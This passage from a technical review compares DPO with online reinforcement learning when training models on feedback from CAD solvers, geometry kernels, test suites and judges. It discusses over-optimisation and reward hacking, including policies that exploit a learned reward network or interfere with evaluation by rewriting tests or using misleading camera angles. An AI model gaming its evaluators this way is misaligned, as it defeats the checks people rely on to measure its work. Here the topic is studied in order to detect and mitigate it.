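Filtering out similar pairs does not change the loss function. Computing the CHES score takes little compute because it needs only one pass of the model over the dataset and no training. For rendered designs, the bigger drawback is losing data, because a filter may remove many of the pairs of nearly identical programs that best isolate a mistake. The number of edits did not predict displacement in the chat data, so it would be better to compute the score than to discard pairs because their code looks alike.

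Alternating DPO with fine-tuning also leaves the DPO loss unchanged. In CADFusion, the fine-tuning pass after each block of DPO can restore any probability that valid sequences lost, and the fine-tuned model then becomes the reference model for the next block. Unlike a likelihood term, fine-tuning raises the probability of sequences known to be correct. But it requires reference programs, which many tasks with a simulator or checker lack.

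### Why some fall is normal

Preferred outputs can become less likely even when nothing has gone wrong. In the earlier example of three programs with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the exact optimum at a beta of 1 lowers the probability of program B from 0.30 to 0.29. B would be the preferred output in a pair with A, but its probability falls because C has a higher score.

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) argues that a fall should be expected after the usual preparation for DPO. The average implicit reward over the reference model's own outputs is

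$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

This average is therefore zero at the start and falls below zero as soon as the policy changes. In the three-program example, it is −0.33 at the optimum. People often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs before DPO. If that model has learned to write outputs just like them, their average log-probability has to fall too. The paper's experiment on Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, is consistent with this. When the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined during DPO. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and that of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

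The argument depends on the preferred outputs being typical of the reference model. In CADFusion they are the better of the model's samples, so their likelihood could rise while the average over all samples fell. The identity also does not explain every case, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement in models that had no fine-tuning before DPO. It does not limit how far the likelihood can fall or show which outputs gain probability. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* itself warns that DPO may lower the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated outputs.

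Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether this fall is harmful. For summarisation models trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, they compared the decline in the implicit reward of held-out preferred summaries with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human ones. Win rates rose at first as the preferred summaries became less likely, and dropped only after the decline passed a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. Their data support the first claim, but the second follows from the identity above only to the extent that the reference model has learned the distribution of preferred summaries.

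There is also some evidence that training against rejected outputs is worth keeping, even though it causes the fall in the probability of preferred outputs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this training may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

Summaries may be a forgiving case, because a post has many acceptable summaries and probability lost by one can easily move to another. A CAD sequence with one wrong token may not render at all. But a renderer or compiler also makes it easy to check whether probability is moving to outputs that fail, by sampling from the policy every few hundred steps, running the outputs and counting the failures. If the preferred outputs' log-probability falls while the failure rate stays steady and scores rise, the fall is probably harmless. CADFusion's failure rate of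 88.87% would have been obvious from a few dozen samples.

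## Over-optimisation as training continues

Over-optimisation is a decline in true quality as training continues to optimise an imperfect measure of it. CADFusion's collapse under DPO alone was immediately visible in the failure rate, but quality can also decline gradually while the outputs still render and the loss keeps improving. Two kinds of error can cause this.

Extrapolation error occurs when the labels are correct and the implicit reward fits them, but the reward misranks outputs outside the pairs and the policy moves towards those the reward overrates. Evaluator error occurs when the evaluator prefers the worse output or ignores something that matters, and the policy learns the evaluator's mistakes. Extrapolation error can still be large when an exact geometry kernel labels only 1,500 pairs. A judge that is shown only the front of a part will miss holes in the back however many pairs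 it labels.

Scoring fresh samples with the evaluator during training helps distinguish extrapolation error from flaws in the evaluator. If the scores fall while the DPO loss improves, extrapolation error is the likely cause. If they rise while an independent measure falls, the cause is probably a flaw in the evaluator.

### How quality changes with distance from the reference model

In the founding study of over-optimisation in DPO, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and three models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one pass with each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of beta. SLiC uses a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in implicit reward, so a pair stops contributing once the difference reaches 1. GPT-4 then compared the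 models' summaries of 256 new posts with summaries from the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At small betas, which allow a larger divergence, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after about a quarter of the pass and then got worse as the divergence kept growing. A quarter of the pass is 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates, and the learning rate took 150 updates to reach its full value. No pair had been repeated by then, so the decline differs from overfitting caused by training on the same data repeatedly. Each win rate has a standard error of about three points, which makes single results unreliable, but the pattern recurs across many runs. It also appeared with Gemma2-2B on dialogue data.

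At the same settings, the smallest model moved furthest from its reference model, and its performance declined almost immediately. The largest model's performance declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

To describe the curve, the researchers borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning with learned reward models:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

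Here $R$ is quality, measured by GPT-4's win rate, and $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The paper writes $b$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to DPO's beta. Quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/b-1}$, and the formula returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger, or when the KL divergence is 7.4 times larger. If quality peaked at a divergence of 4, for example, 39% of the gain would be gone at 16 and all of it at about 30.

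This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data therefore support a single peak but don't favour this formula over the quadratic in $d$. Since the constants come from finished runs, the formula can't predict where the peak will be on a new task.

The usual training statistics don't reveal the peak either. With DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both. The loss was no more informative. In the alloy study, OLMo had wide margins but produced poor designs, which fits this pattern. Accuracy on pairs is measured on existing outputs rather than on what the policy now generates, which determines the win rate.

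As the rank argument above showed, many policies fit the same pairs, so a policy can fit them well and still produce bad outputs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also suggest why a small beta makes this worse. They interpret the trained policy's score for each token as an estimate $Q$ of the value of choosing that token. The estimate depends on the values of all possible next tokens through the expression $\beta\log\sum\exp(Q/\beta)$, even though most of those tokens never followed this text in the data. As beta shrinks, the expression approaches the largest value, so one overrated token can determine the estimate. They don't test this interpretation directly.

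### Length as a shortcut

Human preference data tend to favour longer answers. Earlier work had found that DPO models' answers kept getting longer after their win rate had stopped improving. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured the influence of length by fitting a straight line between the length of each new summary and its log-ratio. Length explained more of the variation in log-ratio in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

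When trained with a length correction in the loss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model won more often once the comparison allowed for length, but at small KL divergences it did worse than with ordinary DPO. Its quality still peaked and then declined, possibly more than without the correction, so length is only one of the features that DPO can over-use. For CAD, DPO might similarly over-use the number of operations in a program if the judge tends to give complicated parts higher scores.

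*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes over-optimised DPO models that write overlong text full of meaningless repetition. It attributes this to neurons becoming redundant during training, and reports that restricting changes to the weights as well as the outputs reduces the problem.

### Larger models and repeated rounds

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models were trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 62,600 chat pairs, and on a larger private dataset. A reward model then compared their answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models. The settings that separated preferred from rejected answers most widely did not give the best results, and with DPO and IPO, very wide gaps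 reduced the estimated win rate, especially after 1,000 updates (about half a pass through UltraFeedback). The best results came at intermediate likelihoods. The study extends the finding to larger models, although it relies on a learned reward model to measure quality.

Training in rounds replaces old pairs with samples from the current policy, which should reduce extrapolation error. But each round usually uses the previous policy as its reference model, so mistakes can build up. Fu and Xue (2026) tested this in *TPMM-DPO* on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. In each round, the policy wrote new answers, a reward model labelled the pairs, and they randomly swapped a fixed share of the labels. The table gives the model's win rate against its fine-tuned starting point, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

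| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With 10% of labels swapped, the drop in the third round is small for a test of 1,000 prompts. The drop was larger on prompts from a different source, where the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. For the last column, Fu and Xue used a weighted average of the earlier policies' parameters as the next reference model. Averaging also helped when no labels were swapped, so it does more than correct for label noise.

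Random swaps imitate a simulator poorly because a simulator makes the same errors every time. The top row is closer to that case, and it shows no decline over three rounds. CADFusion ran for five rounds, and its score with failures counted as zero stopped improving after the third.

Kim and colleagues likewise found no consistent sign of over-optimisation when they repeated DPO with labels from a reward model. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stayed roughly stable. These tests would detect general damage to the model but could miss answers that exploit the reward model's bias towards certain styles.

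### Side effects of an incomplete evaluator

*Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study at Autodesk, shows what can happen to properties that the preference labels leave out. The researchers trained a model to add constraints to flat engineering sketches, such as making two lines parallel or fixing the diameter of a circle. A sketch is fully constrained when no part can move freely, which helps it change predictably when an engineer edits a dimension. If constraints conflict, the sketch may have no solution. The solver may also satisfy the constraints by distorting the sketch, for example by flattening it. The researchers call a sketch unstable if solving it moves any element into a different cell of a four-by-four grid.

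Their model, Vitruvion, writes constraints as a sequence of tokens, so the ordinary DPO loss applies even though it is not a language model. It produced eight sets of constraints for each sketch, and the solver in Autodesk's Fusion software checked them. The preferred set had to constrain the sketch fully, while the rejected set had to leave it under-constrained, over-constrained or unsolvable, with less than 90% of its curves fully constrained. Stability was not a criterion. The researchers did this for two rounds and also tried expert iteration.

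| Share of sketches | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Expert iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully constrained | 34.24% | 64.91% | 71.70% |
| Under-constrained | 46.61% | 14.97% | 13.38% |
| Over-constrained | 15.30% | 12.47% | 7.25% |
| Unsolvable | 3.85% | 7.64% | 7.67% |
| Stable | 92.48% | 87.63% | 85.50% |

DPO nearly doubled the share of fully constrained sketches, but it also doubled the share of unsolvable ones and made distortion more common. Expert iteration had similar side effects, so they don't come from DPO's loss in particular.

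The fall in stability is easy to explain, since a distorted sketch could be the preferred output in a pair. The rise in unsolvable sketches is more surprising, because they could appear as rejected outputs. But they were rare at the start, and under-constrained sketches were about twelve times as common, so most rejected outputs probably had too few constraints. Such pairs train the model to add constraints, and each new one might conflict with another. The solver's two-second limit may also have contributed, because Casey and colleagues counted any sketch that took longer as unsolvable.

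Overall, DPO still improved the model. The share of sketches that were fully constrained, solvable, stable and not over-constrained rose from 33.3% to 59.4%. But among fully constrained sketches, the share that failed another condition rose from 2.7% to 8.5%. The condition they failed was probably stability, because the first four categories in the table don't overlap. The actual increase in distortion may be larger, since some visibly distorted sketches counted as stable on the coarse grid.

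### Exploiting a judge, simulator or test suite

In evaluator exploitation, an output scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator, which goes further than neglecting a property. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) distinguishes between exploiting a judge's blind spots and interfering with the evaluation itself, for instance by rewriting tests or using a misleading camera angle.

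There is little evidence that DPO leads to either. The two nearest cases come from the studies of simulators and formal checks above. Training much longer for stability led to generated objects with flat bases, and a driving controller satisfied all 15 traffic rules without ever stopping. Neither relied on a bug, since an object with a flat base does stand and the rules never required a stop, so both are better examples of an incomplete specification.

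Casey and colleagues did see clear exploitation of the reward with PPO, where the reward came from a network they had trained to predict the solver's verdicts. The predicted score rose steadily while the real share of fully constrained curves fell. The network's training data included too few over-constrained sketches and unusual cases, and they did not update the network as the policy began to generate combinations unlike that data.

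*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of accuracy for a reward model on chat responses. The model predicted preferences correctly 75.9% of the time when the responses contained only tokens that its training data supported, but 58.1% of the time when they contained other tokens. A learned visual judge could have the same weakness. A solver has no training data, but a simulator can also be unreliable for some inputs, as Thermo-Calc is for mixtures that its databases cover poorly.

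DPO offers some protection against over-optimisation. It uses only the order of the scores, so an evaluator's error does no harm unless it changes which output wins. A single round also learns only from existing samples. If one output in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the evaluator, about five of the 5,000 sequences in a round of CADFusion would trigger it. Repeated rounds weaken this protection, because outputs that trigger the flaw win their comparisons and become more common in the next set of samples.

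### What the remedies achieve

#### A larger beta

Raising beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which reduces the decline in quality. But quality rises before it falls, and too large a beta loses some of the improvement. In the summarisation experiments, the best win rates came at intermediate divergences. A larger beta also can't correct wrong labels, because it only makes the policy follow all labels less closely, including the correct ones.

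In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that a large beta in DPO can increase the damage from exploiting reward models in later reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at betas of 0.31, 1 and 2.38, then continued with reinforcement learning on the average score of three reward models. Their measure of accumulated damage from this exploitation rose with beta, from 31 to 43 to 146.

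This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the reinforcement learning stage also depended on beta, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. The measure also counts only the times when the reward models' score had grown more than true accuracy, although the paper describes the gap between them as negative for most of training.

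#### Stopping early

Stopping at the peak avoids the decline, and in the loosely constrained summarisation runs it would also have cut about three quarters of the training. The loss and the accuracy on pairs don't show where the peak is, so finding it requires scoring fresh outputs from the model. The training evaluator can score them to detect extrapolation error, but detecting the evaluator's own errors requires scores from a separate source. For example, a model trained on a visual judge's labels could be checked against exact measurements from a geometry kernel.

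Shi and colleagues propose a signal that needs no evaluator. They track the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the probability is spread evenly among them. With DPO and IPO, the entropy rose and then fell, often peaking at the same time as answer quality. With a hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank as quality declined. They suggest stopping training when the entropy falls below a threshold, but don't report testing any particular threshold.

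The best time to stop training also depends on how the model is evaluated. In the same study, models answered factual questions better when preferred answers kept a high likelihood, but their win rate in comparisons peaked at a lower likelihood. Stopping at the peak win rate would therefore have sacrificed some factual accuracy.

#### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. If an output's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the ratio is 500, but its logarithm is only 6.2. They add a penalty on the average of the ratio itself, which is the chi-squared divergence apart from constants. Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties gives the loss for chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO):

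$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(\rho_w)-\beta\,\phi(\rho_l)\big),\qquad \phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy's probability of an output divided by the reference model's. DPO is the same formula with $\phi(\rho)=\log\rho$. The full method also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to a fixed range.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the optimum under the KL penalty alone can make an output about 22,000 times as likely as before. With both penalties, the limit is around 11 times, up to a constant factor.

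The paper illustrates the difference with four outputs, two of them very rare. In the version below, beta is 0.1 and the reference model writes B and C once in 200 samples each. A set of 100 pairs contains neither, which happens about 13% of the time. The model can represent only two reward functions, one with B as the best output and one with C. The data fit both equally well, and training produces the wrong one.

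| Output | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.401 | 0.934 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.596 | 0.029 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.255 | 0.201 | 0.467 |

DPO puts most of the probability on C, a worthless output that appears in none of the comparisons, and ends up worse than the reference model. It also makes A less likely, even though A is the best output in the data. χPO has learned the same wrong reward but mostly produces A. Raising beta to 0.2 would improve DPO's average to 0.42, but much larger values would lower it towards the reference model's 0.255.

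Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage. To match a given policy, χPO needs only enough data to cover that policy, whereas DPO needs full coverage. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO does not give the same guarantee for models in general. Their proof for χPO assumes that the model can represent the optimum and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which a simulator's labels don't. The best beta also depends on quantities that are unknown in advance.

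The method addresses extrapolation error only. If the evaluator overrates an output that is in the data, that output still wins its comparisons.

#### Several evaluators

Combining evaluators addresses evaluator error more directly, but most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a large reward model standing in for human judgement and smaller ones trained on its labels. One method gives each output the lowest of the smaller models' scores, so an output scores well only if all of them rate it highly. Dai and colleagues note that such ensembles reduce exploitation but do not eliminate it, because models trained on the same data can share errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model between rounds also reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement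 levelled off after about three rounds.

The simplest way to use several evaluators with DPO is to keep a pair only when they agree on the winner, as Chart2Code did with mixed results. Evaluators that work in different ways, such as a visual judge and a geometry kernel, are less likely to miss the same errors than two vision-language models are.

Sometimes the missing information is already available. The Fusion solver reported stability, so Casey and colleagues could have required every preferred output to be stable without extra work. They don't report a DPO run with that rule, but their reinforcement learning runs penalised instability by 0.25 and unsolvable sketches by 1. With all three algorithms they tried, unsolvable sketches became rarer than after supervised fine-tuning, but so did stable ones, whose share fell to between 75.8% and 89.2%. A fully constrained sketch earned a reward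 of 2, so the model lost little reward by distorting a sketch to constrain it.

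## Fresh samples and the comparison with reinforcement learning

In most published comparisons on feedback from solvers, geometry kernels or test suites, reinforcement learning beats DPO, often by a wide margin. But the methods usually differ in more than the loss. Reinforcement learning normally runs and scores new outputs from the current policy before every update, while DPO often trains on outputs from a much older version of the policy. Part of the gap may therefore come from the age of the samples, and DPO can be trained on fresher samples too.

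### Four schedules for sampling

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the schedule with a single number, $s$. This is the number of updates training makes to the policy before copying its latest weights to the model that generates the outputs.

| Form of DPO | When new outputs come in | Updates between samplings ($s$) | Examples |
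|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Before training only | All of them | The alloy and 3D-stability studies |
| Iterated | Between rounds | A whole round | CADFusion, Autodesk's constraint model |
| Semi-online | Every few updates | 5 to 100 | Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments |
| Online | Before every update | 1 | Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments |

All four use the same loss. Its formula does not depend on where the two outputs came from, so the offline form is possible. But stored outputs go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose a CAD model often leaves out the hole in a plate, and training fixes this. If the model now drills the hole twice, no stored pair contains that mistake, and training on the pairs about missing holes has little further effect. New samples address this coverage problem, described earlier, by letting the evaluator judge the policy's current mistakes.

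With new samples, the reference model can either stay frozen or move up to the latest policy at each sampling round. If it moves, the loss only restrains how far the policy changes after each update. On mathematics tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO with a frozen reference model was prone to collapse into very short answers, and that updating the reference model prevented this.

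### Group-relative advantages

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy gradient method that many recent CAD systems use. For each prompt it samples $G$ outputs, runs them and turns their scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ into advantages:

$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantages weight the outputs in the same way as the mean-subtracted scores in the first section. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. If $\rho$ is the policy's probability of an output divided by its probability when sampled, the objective for that output is

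$$\min\big(\rho A_g,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_g\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good output stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely. This makes it fairly safe to take a few updates on the same batch. Many versions apply the limit to each token instead of the whole output.

The leave-one-out method (RLOO) compares each score with the mean of the others in the group. A little algebra shows how close this is to subtracting the group mean $\bar r$:

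$$r_g-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i\neq g}r_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_g-\bar r)$$

With eight samples, the two differ by a constant factor of 8/7. The table lists the four programs from the first section again and adds the initial push from DPO if it trains on all six pairs, measured as before in wins minus half the comparisons. Only the proportions within each row matter.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
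| IoU | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.53 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | +1.23 | +0.31 | 0 | −1.54 |
| DPO, first step | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

DPO uses only the order of the scores, so it pushes B up and C down as hard as it would if their scores differed by more than 0.1. Standard GRPO also loses some information about the size of the gap, because it divides by the standard deviation. A pair with IoUs of 0.83 and 0.82 therefore gets the same advantages, +1 and −1, as a pair with 0.95 and 0.10. Joglekar and colleagues leave out this division.

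For a group of two, GRPO's gradient at the start of training is $-\tfrac12[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)]$. While the policy still equals the reference model, DPO's gradient for the same pair is $\beta$ times this, so both methods push the policy in the same direction. They differ later, as DPO's weight on well-separated pairs shrinks and as GRPO uses larger groups. With fresh samples and a recently updated reference model, though, there is no strong reason to expect very different results.

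### Where reinforcement learning won

In an early comparison on code, DPO did much worse than PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) trained models on competition programming problems and used tests to judge the programs. On the two success rates it reports, offline DPO scored 0.0% and 0.0%, iterated DPO 3.5% and 3.2%, and PPO 19.7% and 22.4%. The new samples in iterated DPO helped, but they closed only a small part of the gap. The zero scores suggest that something went wrong during offline training, as it did when CADFusion trained with DPO alone. The result influenced opinion at the time, but the models and training recipes are now more than two years old.

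The evidence hasn't all pointed one way, since DPO solved more circuits than PPO on the first attempt in the Verilog study described earlier.

#### Constraints for engineering sketches

Autodesk's study is the broadest comparison of methods trained on feedback from a solver. Casey and colleagues started every method from the same fine-tuned version of Vitruvion. The solver-based methods all sampled eight sets of constraints per sketch, except ReMax, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled output with the one the policy produces when it always picks the most likely token. In the table, a sketch counts as a success only if it is fully constrained, solvable and stable, with no excess constraints.

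| Training | Fully constrained | Success in one attempt | Success in eight attempts | Distinct outputs among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.24% | 33.32% | 42.62% | 46.71% |
| DPO, two rounds | 64.91% | 59.38% | 68.32% | 52.79% |
| Expert iteration, two rounds | 71.70% | 64.09% | 72.56% | 62.80% |
| ReMax | 79.84% | 62.74% | 65.89% | 35.80% |
| GRPO | 91.59% | 81.49% | 83.42% | 33.95% |
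| Leave-one-out | 93.05% | 83.57% | 84.96% | 32.11% |

GRPO and leave-one-out perform almost equally well, as one would expect from the algebra. Casey and colleagues standardised the advantages in both, so the methods differed mainly in the clipping and in how they applied the KL penalty.

The models trained by policy gradient produce more repetitive outputs than DPO, so extra attempts help them less. Making eight attempts instead of one adds nine points to DPO's success rate, but only one or two to those of GRPO and leave-one-out. Extra attempts are useful for sketches because the solver can pick out a success without human help. Still, a single attempt from either of the two best models is more likely to succeed than at least one of eight from DPO.

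Casey and colleagues attribute the gap to online sampling, which lets the policy explore more solutions. DPO drew new samples only between its two rounds, so most of its updates used outputs from an older policy. But the results also suggest other causes. Expert iteration followed the same two-round schedule as DPO and still constrained seven percentage points more of the sketches. ReMax had fresh samples throughout, yet it met all the conditions less often than expert iteration, and with eight attempts it fell below DPO.

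Reinforcement learning also used more information from the solver. Its reward included the shares of curves and points that were fully constrained, so it could learn from an improvement from 40% to 60%. The solver added constraints one at a time, and training penalised the tokens of each constraint that caused a conflict. DPO learned only from pairs of a fully constrained result and a clearly worse one. Before DPO training, the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts on only 42.62% of test sketches. If the training sketches were similar, more than half of them provided no preferred output in the first round. Ranking partial results by their share of constrained curves would have made many of these sketches usable without changing the DPO loss.

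Label smoothing may also have held DPO back. Casey and colleagues set it to 0.3, which in its usual form treats each label as having a 30% chance of being wrong. With their beta of 0.1, the formula for the best log-ratio gap gives a target of 8.5, which corresponds to changing the odds by a factor of about 4,800. A solver's verdicts don't need this allowance for error, although limiting the gap does protect against over-training.

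Online training did not always work either. PPO with rewards directly from the solver collapsed, apparently because high rewards were too rare. Blocking plainly invalid constraints during sampling made every reinforcement learning method worse, and Casey and colleagues suspect this is because the model lost useful negative examples.

#### Shape overlap in cadrille

Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *cadrille*, compared the methods on a task much closer to the CAD examples in earlier sections. Their two-billion-parameter vision-language model writes CadQuery code from images, text or point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface). They first used supervised fine-tuning on about a million generated programs, then trained the model on images of parts from two collections, DeepCAD and Fusion 360, without reference code. The reward was ten times the IoU, or −10 for a program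 that produced no valid part. To save time, they kept only the parts on which the fine-tuned model's average reward was below 7.5, which left about 53,000.

For DPO, the fine-tuned model generated five programs per part. Each training step used two of them, chosen at random, with the higher-reward program as the preferred one. After ten passes, the current policy became the reference model for ten more. In the online method, a variant of GRPO, the model generated 16 new programs each time it came to a part and was trained on the four with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Both methods used 20 passes in total. The table gives results for image input. CC3D is a set of scanned objects that was not used for training in either method.

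| | Fine-tuning only | DPO | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, DeepCAD | 86.1% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| IoU, Fusion 360 | 77.6% | 78.5% | 84.6% |
| IoU, CC3D | 56.1% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| Invalid, DeepCAD | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Invalid, Fusion 360 | 3.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Invalid, CC3D | 7.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

DPO halved the failures on two of the three test sets but hardly changed the shapes. Online training improved everything, including results on point clouds, which this stage of training did not use.

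Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that the best stored sample for each part sets an upper limit on DPO's performance. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the loss raises the odds of one program over another but does not prevent the policy from producing a program better than both. Suppose the best stored program for a plate has the right thickness but a misplaced hole. If the preferred programs for other parts tend to have well-placed holes, training can lead the model to get both right, which no stored program for that plate does. The limit also cannot apply directly to test parts, because they have no stored samples.

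The paper's results allow a rough check because they include CAD-Recode's IoU when an oracle picks the best of several attempts. CAD-Recode is an earlier model, about as accurate on point clouds as cadrille was before this training.

| IoU from point clouds | DeepCAD | Fusion 360 | CC3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-Recode, one attempt | 87.1% | 79.1% | 60.5% |
| CAD-Recode, best of two | 89.9% | 83.6% | 64.5% |
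| CAD-Recode, best of ten | 92.0% | 87.8% | 74.2% |
| cadrille with DPO, one attempt | 88.1% | 80.9% | 61.3% |
| cadrille with online training, one attempt | 90.2% | 85.0% | 67.9% |

DPO did not reach even the best of two samples, so it was well short of the best of five stored samples, which may have been its limit. The online model passed the best of two but not the best of ten. These results come from test parts and a different model, so the comparison is only approximate, but it gives no sign that DPO had reached a limit.

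With only two stored samples per part, DPO lowered IoU on DeepCAD images from 86.1% to 77.3%. With three, IoU was 86.2%. Over-training could explain the drop, since two samples make a single pair, which training repeats for 20 passes. A ceiling set by the stored samples cannot explain it, because the better of two samples is on average better than one.

The weaker claim that stored samples limit what DPO can learn is reasonable, because programs the policy starts to write later never get a label. But the experiment can't isolate this effect, because online training also had far more feedback. DPO's five programs for each of 53,000 parts take 265,000 kernel runs. Online training's sixteen programs per part on each of 20 passes take about 17 million, or 64 times as many.

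### The loss or the age of the samples

To separate the two explanations, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and varied the schedule, then compared online DPO with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, and separately on chat prompts, where a reward model scored the replies. They measured mathematical accuracy on Math500 and NuminaMath, and tested chat performance on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o.

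| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | no resampling | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not run | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
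| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained a little over half as much as online DPO. GRPO and online DPO differ by 0.6 points there, well within the error, and in chat each leads on one benchmark. Updating the sampling model to match the policy only once every 100 updates did not hurt performance in mathematics, even though the policy trained on 6,400 problems in that interval, at 64 per update.

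In mathematics, the offline run kept its reference model frozen while the semi-online and online runs updated theirs, which could explain some of their gain. But in chat, every run kept the reference model frozen and the gap between offline and online DPO was even larger, so fresh samples must account for most of the difference. The chat scores may somewhat overstate the benefit of online training, because the reward model scored long replies higher and the policy learned to write them.

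Other changes to the loss made little difference once the samples were fresh. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and then adding the GRPO loss to this version, but neither change had a clear benefit. Adding a likelihood term didn't help either. They note that the preferred answers' log-probabilities fell little during training, so there was little for the term to prevent. Likelihood displacement may therefore be less of a problem with fresh samples, at least in mathematics.

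*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that iterated DPO consistently beat offline DPO. A possible reason it gives is that labels on new outputs add information the policy lacks, since a separately trained preference model judged these outputs more accurately than the policy's implicit reward did. Labels from an exact solver or kernel should add even more.

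This may carry over only partly to rendered and simulated designs. DPO suits mathematics because an answer is either right or wrong, so a pair with one of each keeps all the information from the checker. With a graded score such as IoU, a pair leaves out the size of the difference between two designs. Fresh samples would not restore it, though the margin and regression losses described earlier could.

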